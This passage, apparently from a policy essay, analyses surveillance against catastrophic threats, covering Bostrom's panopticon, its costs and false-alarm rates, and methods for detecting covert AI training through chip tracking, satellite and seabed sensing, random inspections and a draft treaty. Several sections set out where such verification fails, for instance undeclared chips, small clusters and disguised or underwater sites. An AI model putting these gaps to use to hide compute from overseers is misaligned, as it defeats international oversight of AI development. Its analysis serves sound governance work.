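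Sotos uses the same calculation in his model. He multiplies the number of people able to end civilisation, E, by the yearly probability, P, that each of them does so, and shows that civilisation's median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With 10,000 such people and a probability of one in ten million each, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and the median is about 700 years, but the cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent within about ten years. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

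Sotos also says that nobody knows whether any measure short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring P to zero. However, the guardian doesn't need P to reach zero, because cutting either E or P by a factor of ten makes the median ten times longer. He recommends developing defences, which reduce E because fewer people can then cause a catastrophe.

Real estimates of yearly risk are scarce. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain capabilities. If those risks held for a century, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic would be about 74 per cent at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher. However, the experts did not forecast risk over a century, and most epidemics would not end civilisation. Human-caused epidemics can also include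 accidental ones, which a guardian looking only for attackers would miss.

### How much warning there is

Premise 3 adds a deadline. A guardian's lead time is the time between the first moment a watcher could recognise an attempt and the last moment anyone could stop it. Its length depends on the answers to Bostrom's three questions about a dangerous technology.

The time a guardian has to intervene depends on how long it takes to use the technology destructively. It would have a few hours at best to stop a bomb that anybody can make in an afternoon, but months to stop one that takes a team a year, provided that something reveals the project early on.

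How complete monitoring would have to be depends on how observable the actions it is meant to prevent are. A long project gives no warning if nothing about it can be detected until the end. Work that needs a building, a large power supply or a chain of suppliers is easier to detect than work on a bench at home.

A watcher also has to tell these actions apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit, which it can't do when the action is buying glass and batteries. A guardian could get earlier warning by treating every such purchase as suspicious, but this would cause a very large number of false alarms.

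How often the guardian has to look also depends on the lead time. Suppose a forbidden project becomes recognisable two months before it is complete, and stopping it takes two weeks. The guardian then has a window of about six weeks to detect it in time. If inspectors come every six months, on dates unrelated to the project's schedule, they have about a one in four chance of arriving in that window. If they come every six weeks, at least one visit will fall within it, assuming that the inspectors recognise what they see. If the window is one afternoon, only continuous observation is enough. The case for real-time surveillance of everyone therefore depends on short lead times as well as on large numbers of possible attackers.

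Longer projects also give a guardian several chances to detect them. If a project must pass through six steps, and the guardian has an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing each in time, the project has a 0.1^6, or one in a million, chance of escaping. Fairly ordinary monitoring would then catch 99.9999 per cent of such projects. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because a group careful enough to get past one check is more likely to get past the others.

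The number of steps also affects who the attackers are likely to be. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that either a powerful or a weak actor might attempt. When the chain is long, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. A technology that removes steps therefore gives the guardian fewer chances to notice an attack and more people to worry about.

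### The chokepoint condition

*Who Should We Fear More* finds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. This suggests a much less intrusive way to reach high coverage. If every dangerous route needs a scarce, visible input, the guardian can monitor that input instead of people. Near-total monitoring of people is needed only where no such input exists.

Anyone who could account for all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the world could monitor nuclear weapons development without tracking energy purchases. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 at a wholesale price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many private buyers could afford that, so energy cannot be what makes the weapons so expensive. He says it is fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium in the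 form a crude bomb would need, and that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty controls its distribution.

The condition is demanding because it covers every route. An attacker could evade the guardian with a new method that doesn't need the scarce input. The guardian must also detect the input early enough to respond. Accounting for plutonium would help little if missing material went unnoticed until a bomb exploded.

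A chokepoint can be enough even if it is imperfect. *Delay, Detect, Defend* estimates that secure and universal screening of synthetic DNA orders can cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, which is equivalent here to about 99 per cent coverage. If 10,000 people were able to act and one in 10,000 of them were willing, screening would reduce the expected number of successful attempts from 1 to 0.01. Against 8,000 would-be attackers, it would leave 80, so a chokepoint that is good enough for a weapon only specialists can make may be useless against one that anyone can make. The estimate depends on every supplier taking part.

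### A guardian with a lead

So far, the deadline for detection has been the moment just before harm occurs. A guardian far more capable than its rivals might be able to wait longer, because it could stop threats that a weaker one couldn't.

This is plausible for a rival superintelligence that starts out weak and needs time to grow. Suppose the guardian is a thousand times as capable by some measure, and the rival's capability doubles every six months. The rival needs about ten doublings to catch up, so the guardian has nearly five years to find it and shut it down. If the rival's capability doubled every week, the guardian would have about ten weeks. A big lead therefore helps little unless the guardian also knows how fast a rival could improve.

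A lead helps less against a pathogen, because the germ spreads regardless of how capable the person who released it is. Sotos writes that if people are not already vaccinated, someone must detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and give them to people, all before the disease takes hold. A superintelligent guardian might do the research in hours, but it would still have to manufacture and deliver the doses. It could tolerate late detection only if it had built those defences beforehand.

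To rely on its lead, the guardian would need an upper limit on what any undiscovered project could achieve. It would have to estimate how much computing power it cannot see, how much capability the best methods can get from that computing power, and how quickly a hidden AI could improve itself. Counting chips might provide part of this information. Methods are harder to track, because one good idea could make a small, unnoticed stock of chips sufficient.

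A very intelligent guardian would have some advantage over its rivals, since it might already have thought of most of the ideas they could use. But the rivals of Goertzel's AI Nanny would not share its inhibition against quickly becoming more intelligent, so a lead that was safe at first might not be safe fifty years later. Bostrom adds that if one actor has enough of an advantage to impose its will on the rest of the world, a weak or latent form of global governance presumably exists already. Such an actor could order inspections instead of guessing how far behind everyone else was.

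## Bostrom's high-tech panopticon and what it would take

A guardian would have to watch nearly everyone nearly all the time to protect against easy nukes. Bostrom describes one way to do this in a short vignette called the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century, in which an unseen inspector at the centre could look into any cell. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault treated Bentham's design as a model of modern power, because prisoners who never know whether the inspector is looking police themselves.

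Bostrom's high-tech panopticon must detect what the apocalyptic residual are doing and stop them in time, because the threat of punishment does not deter them.

### The freedom tag

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He presents it as a successor to prisoners' ankle tags, police bodycams and mobile phones. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

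The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. This is how the system copes with premise 4. Buying glass and a battery looks innocent, but a camera at the wearer's neck could record the wearer putting them together in a particular arrangement that doesn't.

When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches the feed on several screens and listens through headphones. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, and can also send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. Police may arrest the few people who carry on with a forbidden activity after repeated warnings.

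People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. To protect privacy, the system automatically blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for signs of abuse.

Bostrom says the details are only illustrative, and glasses could replace the necklace. The software could also send an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would be required to watch it. If at least ten of them thought it needed a closer look, the software would pass it to the authorities. In a partial version, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. Somebody would have to identify the suspects in advance, which is impossible if premise 4 is true.

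The tag is suited to detecting weapons that people make by hand. It would be much less useful against a rival superintelligence, because an officer who could see a programmer's screen would still have to work out what the program does.

### The cost

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.12 trillion a year. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts world GDP of about $126 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. The system would cost about 0.9 per cent of that GDP, and would stay under 1 per cent until the population passed 9 billion.

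When Bostrom claimed in 2019 that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, this was true only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. At market rates, world output that year was about $88 trillion, and monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about 1.2 per cent of it. By 2026, growth had made the claim true on both measures.

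However, the $140 is a supposition, and Bostrom does not estimate what a tag would really cost. It comes to about 1.6 cents per person per hour, which would have to pay for the device, data connection, storage and AI analysis. If the tag sent a single video stream at 1 megabit per second, each person would produce about 11 gigabytes a day, or nearly 4 terabytes a year. The operators could delete most of this quickly, but the software would have to analyze all of it as it arrived. Richer countries would probably have to pay for poorer ones too, since $140 is a substantial part of the average yearly income in the poorest countries.

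Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But those savings come only if the authorities use the tags against ordinary crime, not just to look for preparations for mass destruction.

### False alarms

If the software wrongly flagged an innocent person on 0.1 per cent of days, each wearer would have a false alarm about once every three years, which many people might tolerate. Across 8 billion people, though, there would be 8 million false alarms a day. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 1.3 million hours a day, or roughly 170,000 eight-hour shifts. With each officer working 220 days a year, the stations would have to employ about 280,000.

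Almost none of the alerts would come from plotters. Even if all 8,000 would-be attackers in the easy nukes example set off an alert on the same day, they would account for only about one alert in a thousand. If each set off one alert at some point during the year, there would be about 22 real alerts a day, or one in 365,000. The average officer would review more than 10,000 alerts a year and come across a real plotter about once in 35 years.

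An officer whose earlier alerts had proved innocent would have good reason to expect the next one to be innocent too, but must almost never dismiss a real one. Easy nukes would require 99.9999 per cent coverage, which leaves almost no room for mistakes by the tag, the software, the officer or the police who respond. A second officer could check each case, but this would double the labour and would help less if both officers tended to make the same mistakes.

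The assumed error rate is also harder to reach than it looks. If the software judges a person's day in ten-second clips, it makes 8,640 judgements a day, so a daily error rate of 0.1 per cent allows only one false alarm in about 8.6 million clips. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent clip in a thousand might do very well in a test, but its error rate would be more than 8,000 times too high. If everyone wore the device around their neck, it would produce about 69 billion alerts a day, and reviewing them would take about 1.4 billion officers on duty. These totals are somewhat too high, because neighbouring clips look alike and many errors would merge into a single alert. Even so, accuracy in recognising everyday activities would be weak evidence that the panopticon could work.

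The engineers could set the software to flag fewer people, but then it would miss more plotters. They would also have no recordings of anyone making a weapon that nobody has invented yet, so they would need to train the software on staged examples. Faulty tags would add another 8 million alerts a day if one in a thousand broke or lost its connection daily and an officer had to check on each wearer.

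AI could take over part of the review by questioning the wearer and closing the obvious cases. This would reduce the number of officers needed but add another stage where the system could wrongly clear a plotter. Random citizens could do the work instead, as in Bostrom's variant, but 8 million alerts a day with 100 viewers each would require 800 million viewings a day, or an average of one clip every ten days for everyone in the world.

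What the authorities do about an alert matters as much as how many there are. Bostrom mentions a harsher policy for a world without universal monitoring, which is to lock up anybody whom unreliable indicators give more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. A single alert in the example above falls short of even this standard, since at best one in a thousand is real. (He also suggests a milder policy of denying suspects the necessary equipment and materials, which would work only if these were easy to control.)

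### The Stasi's staff and informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is one comparison for the labour involved. According to the BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's records, it had about 91,000 full-time employees by 1988 and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who mostly informed on people they knew. German broadcaster DW's article *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a country of 16 million people. About one East German in 57 was therefore a Stasi employee or collaborator, and about one in 176 was a full-time employee.

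The panopticon would have 280,000 officers, almost as many as the Stasi's employees and informers combined, but they would watch 500 times as many people. To match the Stasi's ratio of staff and informers to population, the world would need about 45 million full-time staff and 95 million informers.

This comparison favours the panopticon because it leaves out the inspectors, police, technicians and supervisors, but the Stasi's staff also spied abroad and guarded government buildings. Even if the panopticon needed ten times as many people as the officers alone, it would employ only about one person in 2,900. So if the software reached the assumed error rate, labour would not be the main obstacle.

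Employing so many people creates an information hazard. Officers must be trained to recognise forbidden activity, and when the danger is a simple recipe, that training may teach them the recipe. If one person in a million were willing to use it, a staff of 280,000 would contain an expected 0.28 such people. This matters a great deal while the authorities are still trying to keep the recipe secret, but little once everyone knows it.

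### Two routes to the panopticon

Bostrom considers two ways societies might come to accept such a system. One is gradual drift. Collecting and analysing information about people gets easier, and many uses of it are convenient or profitable, such as targeted advertising and charging different customers different prices. The public also wants the authorities to prevent child abuse and small-scale terrorism, and authoritarian governments want to suppress their opponents. Eventually monitoring is so close to complete that one more step would create the panopticon.

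Drift toward wider surveillance probably would not produce the coverage a guardian needs. Companies watch people when it is profitable, and a system that reached 99 per cent of the world's population would miss 80 million people, including about 80 would-be attackers. Separate systems built to sell things or catch thieves also might not detect somebody making a weapon. Bostrom admits that encryption and anonymity tools make the outlook online less clear, but he argues that strong surveillance in physical space would extend to the digital world, because cameras could record what people type and read without breaking their encryption. That argument applies to a finished panopticon and does little to show that drift would produce one.

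The other route is a crash programme, in which states might rush to create universal surveillance if a Type 1 vulnerability became frighteningly clear. Bostrom expects that the panopticon would have wide support as an urgent priority after several cities had been destroyed.

But a crash programme depends on people having seen the danger and survived it. If the first use of a weapon could kill billions, there might be no smaller disaster to serve as a warning, and Bostrom concedes that without such clear evidence the will to act may never appear. Even a danger that everybody accepts may not be enough. During the Cold War, both superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which successfully curbed the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent, although it required far less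 of ordinary people than wearing a camera around the neck would.

Time is the other difficulty, because Bostrom expects that the warning could be far too short to build the system in.

### Building it early and leaving it on standby

Bostrom proposes building the surveillance capability in advance and at first using it far below its full capacity. If a dangerous discovery then appeared, the authorities could switch on intense monitoring almost at once. He argues that a civilisation with this capability would already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, even while the system was mostly idle.

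The obvious objection to such a system is that it could be abused. Bostrom quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there for anyone who later wanted to misuse them. Bostrom accepts that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way, and suggests that technical and institutional safeguards could reduce the risk.

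Standby also has practical problems that Bostrom doesn't discuss. Distributing 8 billion tags would take too long once an emergency began, so people would already need to be wearing them or living among equivalent sensors. The stations would need trained officers even while there was little for them to do. Operators would have to adapt the software to recognise a new danger within hours, without knowing how many false alarms the new settings would cause. A system that had never been used at full scale might fail in an emergency. Regular full-scale tests would reveal faults, but frequent tests would mean often running the surveillance that standby is meant to hold in reserve.

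The partial use Bostrom allows for might solve some of this. The authorities could, for instance, run the system continuously in a few high-security laboratories and extend it if a danger appeared. That would test the equipment and the officers, but not in the millions of ordinary kitchens and workshops where most false alarms would occur.

Bostrom is careful about how strongly he endorses any of this. After he gave a TED talk on the idea in Vancouver, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, described him as suggesting that people implement the system. He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he spoke of "huge downsides" and "massive risks". Still, the paper argues at length for building such a system early and leaves most of the arguments against surveillance to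 others.

### What being watched does to people

The monitoring would do some harm even if nobody abused it. Bostrom expects that people might become more guarded and conventional if they believed everything they said was on the record, and that those with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of life could no longer stay anonymous. But he also thinks surveillance could increase trust and so encourage kinds of cooperation that people now avoid for fear of being cheated.

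The best measurements come from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied how people from counties with different proportions of informers fared after reunification. Informers made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county, ranging from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. They linked these proportions to a long-running household survey that began questioning East Germans in June 1990.

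A simple comparison between counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already discontented or poor. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. East Germany was highly centralised, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own surveillance strategies, so these counties had much the same policies but different densities of informers. To remove the influence of purely local reasons for recruiting, the economists also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district.

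The economists found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of Stasi informers, a little over a third of the average, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation and worsened a measure of reciprocal behaviour by 0.18. People from more heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. The same increase in informers lowered individual income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Trust fell before the economic losses appeared, which fits the economists' view that the loss of trust contributed to them. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, a research institute's summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that more heavily spied-on counties had fewer patents per head, and that ending all spying would have raised electoral turnout by 1.8 percentage points.

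These effects may not carry over to the panopticon. Stasi informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues, so it was reasonable to learn to distrust other people. A tag that everyone can see wouldn't give people that reason to distrust each other. The Stasi also punished dissent. It could keep students out of university and block promotions, and dissidents' relatives often suffered too. The study can't separate the effect of this punishment from the effect of being watched. A guardian that ignored everything except preparations for mass destruction might do much less damage.

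On the other hand, the study compares people who all lived under the Stasi, with more or fewer informers around them, so it does not measure the full effect of moving from no such surveillance to constant surveillance. The tag would also monitor moments that no informer saw, and its wearers would have to trust the guardian's good intentions. People might feel the effects of surveillance even while the system was on standby, just as the inmates in Bentham's prison behave as if watched because they can't tell when the inspector is looking.

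An income loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, several times the tag's supposed price of $140. German incomes are far above the world average, so the loss elsewhere would be smaller in money terms, but even a fraction of it could exceed the cost of the equipment.

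## Signs that reveal a covert AI project

Premise 4, that attempts look like ordinary activity until late, holds for a bomb made from household materials but not for a rival superintelligence, at least with the methods of 2026.

Developers train an AI by running enormous numbers of calculations that gradually adjust the system until it performs well. This takes compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. Engineers count the calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations) and often measure equipment against the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of high-end chips by early 2025. Few organisations can buy, house and power that much equipment, and doing so leaves traces.

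### What a large project leaves behind

| Trace | Who can observe it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Manufacturers, distributors and governments that can demand their records | When the buyer places the order |
| Specialist staff | Colleagues, employers and intelligence agencies | From recruitment onwards |
| Construction | Planning offices, and anyone with satellite images | While the builders are at work |
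| Cooling equipment | Satellites and aircraft | Before the chips are switched on |
| Electricity | Utilities, and satellites that can see the power lines | Lines during construction, demand once the chips run |
| Heat | Satellites with thermal cameras | Once the chips run |
| Network traffic | The operator, and inspectors with access to the cables | Once training starts |

Chip purchases are the earliest trace of a covert AI project and the hardest to avoid. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to these companies could follow each new chip from factory to buyer.

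Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips with no known owner, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Some of these may be on the black market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Epoch has located the buildings that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

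Observers may also notice a covert project while its data centre is under construction. In an interview in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a geospatial intelligence specialist says that commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases are enough to follow the building of the largest data centres. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible from space. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging.

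Electricity use can narrow the search for a covert AI project but can't identify one by itself. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls with working hours. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. The number of sites that use this much power is small enough to make such inspections manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, which is probably an undercount. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so a thermal camera gives much the same information, and a foreign state can use one without asking the utility.

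Few people have the right skills, which also makes a covert project easier to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cite the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large training budget. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, a rival government might well notice. A data centre also needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, who may know little about AI but can describe what they installed.

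Chips exchange far more data while training a new AI than while running a finished one, so network traffic is good evidence of which is happening. But only people inside the facility can reach the cables that carry it.

### How small a project can be and still show

Most of these traces fade as the project gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of different sizes. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. This combination is odd, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

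Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a very small sample, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not cover deliberately disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if its owner is trying to hide it, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

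Size also affects how much time a guardian has to act. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most their draft would allow in one training run, in under three hours, which is too little time for anyone to detect the run and stop it. Other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same cluster nearly four months. A guardian that waits for training to start may therefore have months or no time at all, so it would do better to look for the facility.

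For a project of 100,000 chips, premise 4 is nearly backwards. The project is easiest to spot at the beginning, when somebody has to order the chips and put up the building, and harder to spot once everything is in place. At 1,000 chips, premise 4 starts to look right, since the building could pass for a supermarket.

### A data centre on the seabed

The seabed is an extreme test of how well a large AI project could hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a leading AI on 100,000 H100s in sealed pods there, and whether anyone would notice.

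Such a cluster would draw about 150 to 200 MW, far more than any underwater data centre so far. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kW. Fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but none contained the kind of chips used to train AI. Teague and colleagues think a submarine cable could easily power the cluster, and the sea would cool it.

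The main obstacle to hiding a large AI cluster underwater is repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Fixing them often means unplugging a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre, which is hard to do in a sealed pod under 35 metres of water. A rich state could install many spare links instead, but this would take a lot of money and time.

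Teague and colleagues then consider what each kind of sensor would pick up. For heat, the calculation is:

warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 MW of heat into the sea would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming a current of 0.17 metres per second, mixing through 10 metres of water and a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. In a calm lake or inlet the water could warm by 0.7°C or more, so an operator trying to hide would avoid sheltered places. Satellites that measure sea temperature accurately also produce coarse images, and clouds often block their view.

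Sound carries further, and a floating underwater microphone could probably pick up the hum of the pods' transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The hum would be at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the mains supply. But a state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a foreign navy would have to place the microphone inside them without permission. The hum wouldn't prove much either, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound. To confirm the source, somebody would need to send an underwater drone to image the seabed with sonar, and a watchful state would probably detect the drone. Teague and colleagues conclude that a treaty would have to allow such surveys expressly.

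Satellite cameras and radar can't see a pod at that depth, but they can detect its construction. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and only 20 to 30 of those can handle heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar can find those that turn off their transponders. But a state might have laid its cables before anybody began watching. Repairs would then offer the best remaining chance of detection, since they would bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly.

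Teague and colleagues conclude that a wealthy state that cares more about secrecy than cost could build an underwater cluster, but is unlikely to choose one. This is only partly reassuring, because one of their reasons is that hiding a cluster on land is easier. It could be underground, with the digging passed off as mining, or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and staff can come and go without attracting attention.

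### Checking what known data centres do

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its owner uses it for. Baker and colleagues say an inspecting state needs to establish that the owner described the work accurately, that the work followed the rules, that the same data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A state can cheat if any one of these checks has a gap, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

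Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. Network taps attached to the cables could intercept the data passing between chips. Sensors such as power meters could show roughly how much work a data centre did, for comparison with the owner's report. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images only as a supplement because these are less robust.

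The technical layers aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until researchers have solved a long list of engineering problems, including making chips and sensors that resist tampering. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each member of a covert project had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, a project with 500 people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a year without a report, and one with 50 people about a 60 per cent chance. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and threaten them with prison, so the real odds of secrecy are probably better.

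*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a longer survey from MIRI, puts more weight on physical access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They could begin immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

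Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and several small ones could work together as one.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips are used. The owner lists the jobs each chip ran, inspectors re-run some of them on computers that both sides trust, and the owner then has to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run. Limiting the connections between chips would also help. In one example, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. These groups could still be used to answer users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many kinds of agreement is feasible, though most of their methods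 need years of development first.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It compares conducting an unapproved training run in front of on-site inspectors to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing. The comparison is fair for declared facilities, though a dangerous AI could still arise inside one.

### Random checks of declared chips

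Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data centre, but checking a random sample is enough. This proposal goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind AI model.

Suppose that a fraction f of the declared chips is doing forbidden work, and that checking such a chip always exposes it. One random check then misses the cheating with probability 1 − f. If inspectors make n independent checks, they all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one chip in breach is:

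1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of chips are in breach and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, because the chance of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

If a cheat used 1 per cent of the chips, inspectors would need about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection. A 99.9999 per cent chance, the level that easy nukes would demand, would take about 1,375 checks, less than five times as many. Smaller breaches take more checks to find. A 95 per cent chance takes roughly 3/f checks, where f is the share of chips the cheat uses, so a cheat who used only 0.1 per cent would force inspectors to make about 3,000. If a check exposed a chip in covert use only half the time,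 inspectors would need twice as many checks.

This calculation doesn't cover undeclared chips, because inspectors draw their sample from the owner's list. A state could declare a million chips, use all of them honestly and hide another 100,000. Since f is zero among the declared chips, the formula would give a zero chance of detection however many checks the inspectors make.

Inspectors need clues about where to look, such as a gap in the sales records, an odd electricity bill or a tip from an informant. If one facility were hidden among 30,000 possible buildings, 300 random visits would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

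### Thresholds and inspections in a draft treaty

MIRI's draft agreement shows what a system built on these methods would ask of governments. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge, aim for nearly every other state to join, and keep the restrictions until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Their main limits depend on how much calculation goes into training:

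| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no need to report it |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing AI systems. The main ban is strict by today's standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading systems in 2025, used about three times as much computation as the ban allows.

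Any cluster with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a registered facility. States would have 120 days to find all such clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would monitor how owners used the registered chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

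Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would not affect most people. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, which raises separate problems.

Under the draft, a state with credible information about a suspected secret site can request a challenge inspection. Each inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That puts some pressure on a state with something to hide, but the other side would still not know what was in the building.

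The other weak point is that states must register clusters as small as 16 chips, but satellites can reliably find only those with roughly 10,000 or more. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of 1,000 may or may not be feasible and that below 100 it may become quite difficult. Their treaty text gives states 120 days to register the 16-chip clusters, but in an appendix they expect this to last into the second year. To find the smaller clusters, they would rely on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and undercover operations against smugglers. These measures reach further into ordinary commerce than photographing data centres does, though they still concern buyers of expensive, specialised equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of such a treaty most likely to fail.

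### The footprint is shrinking

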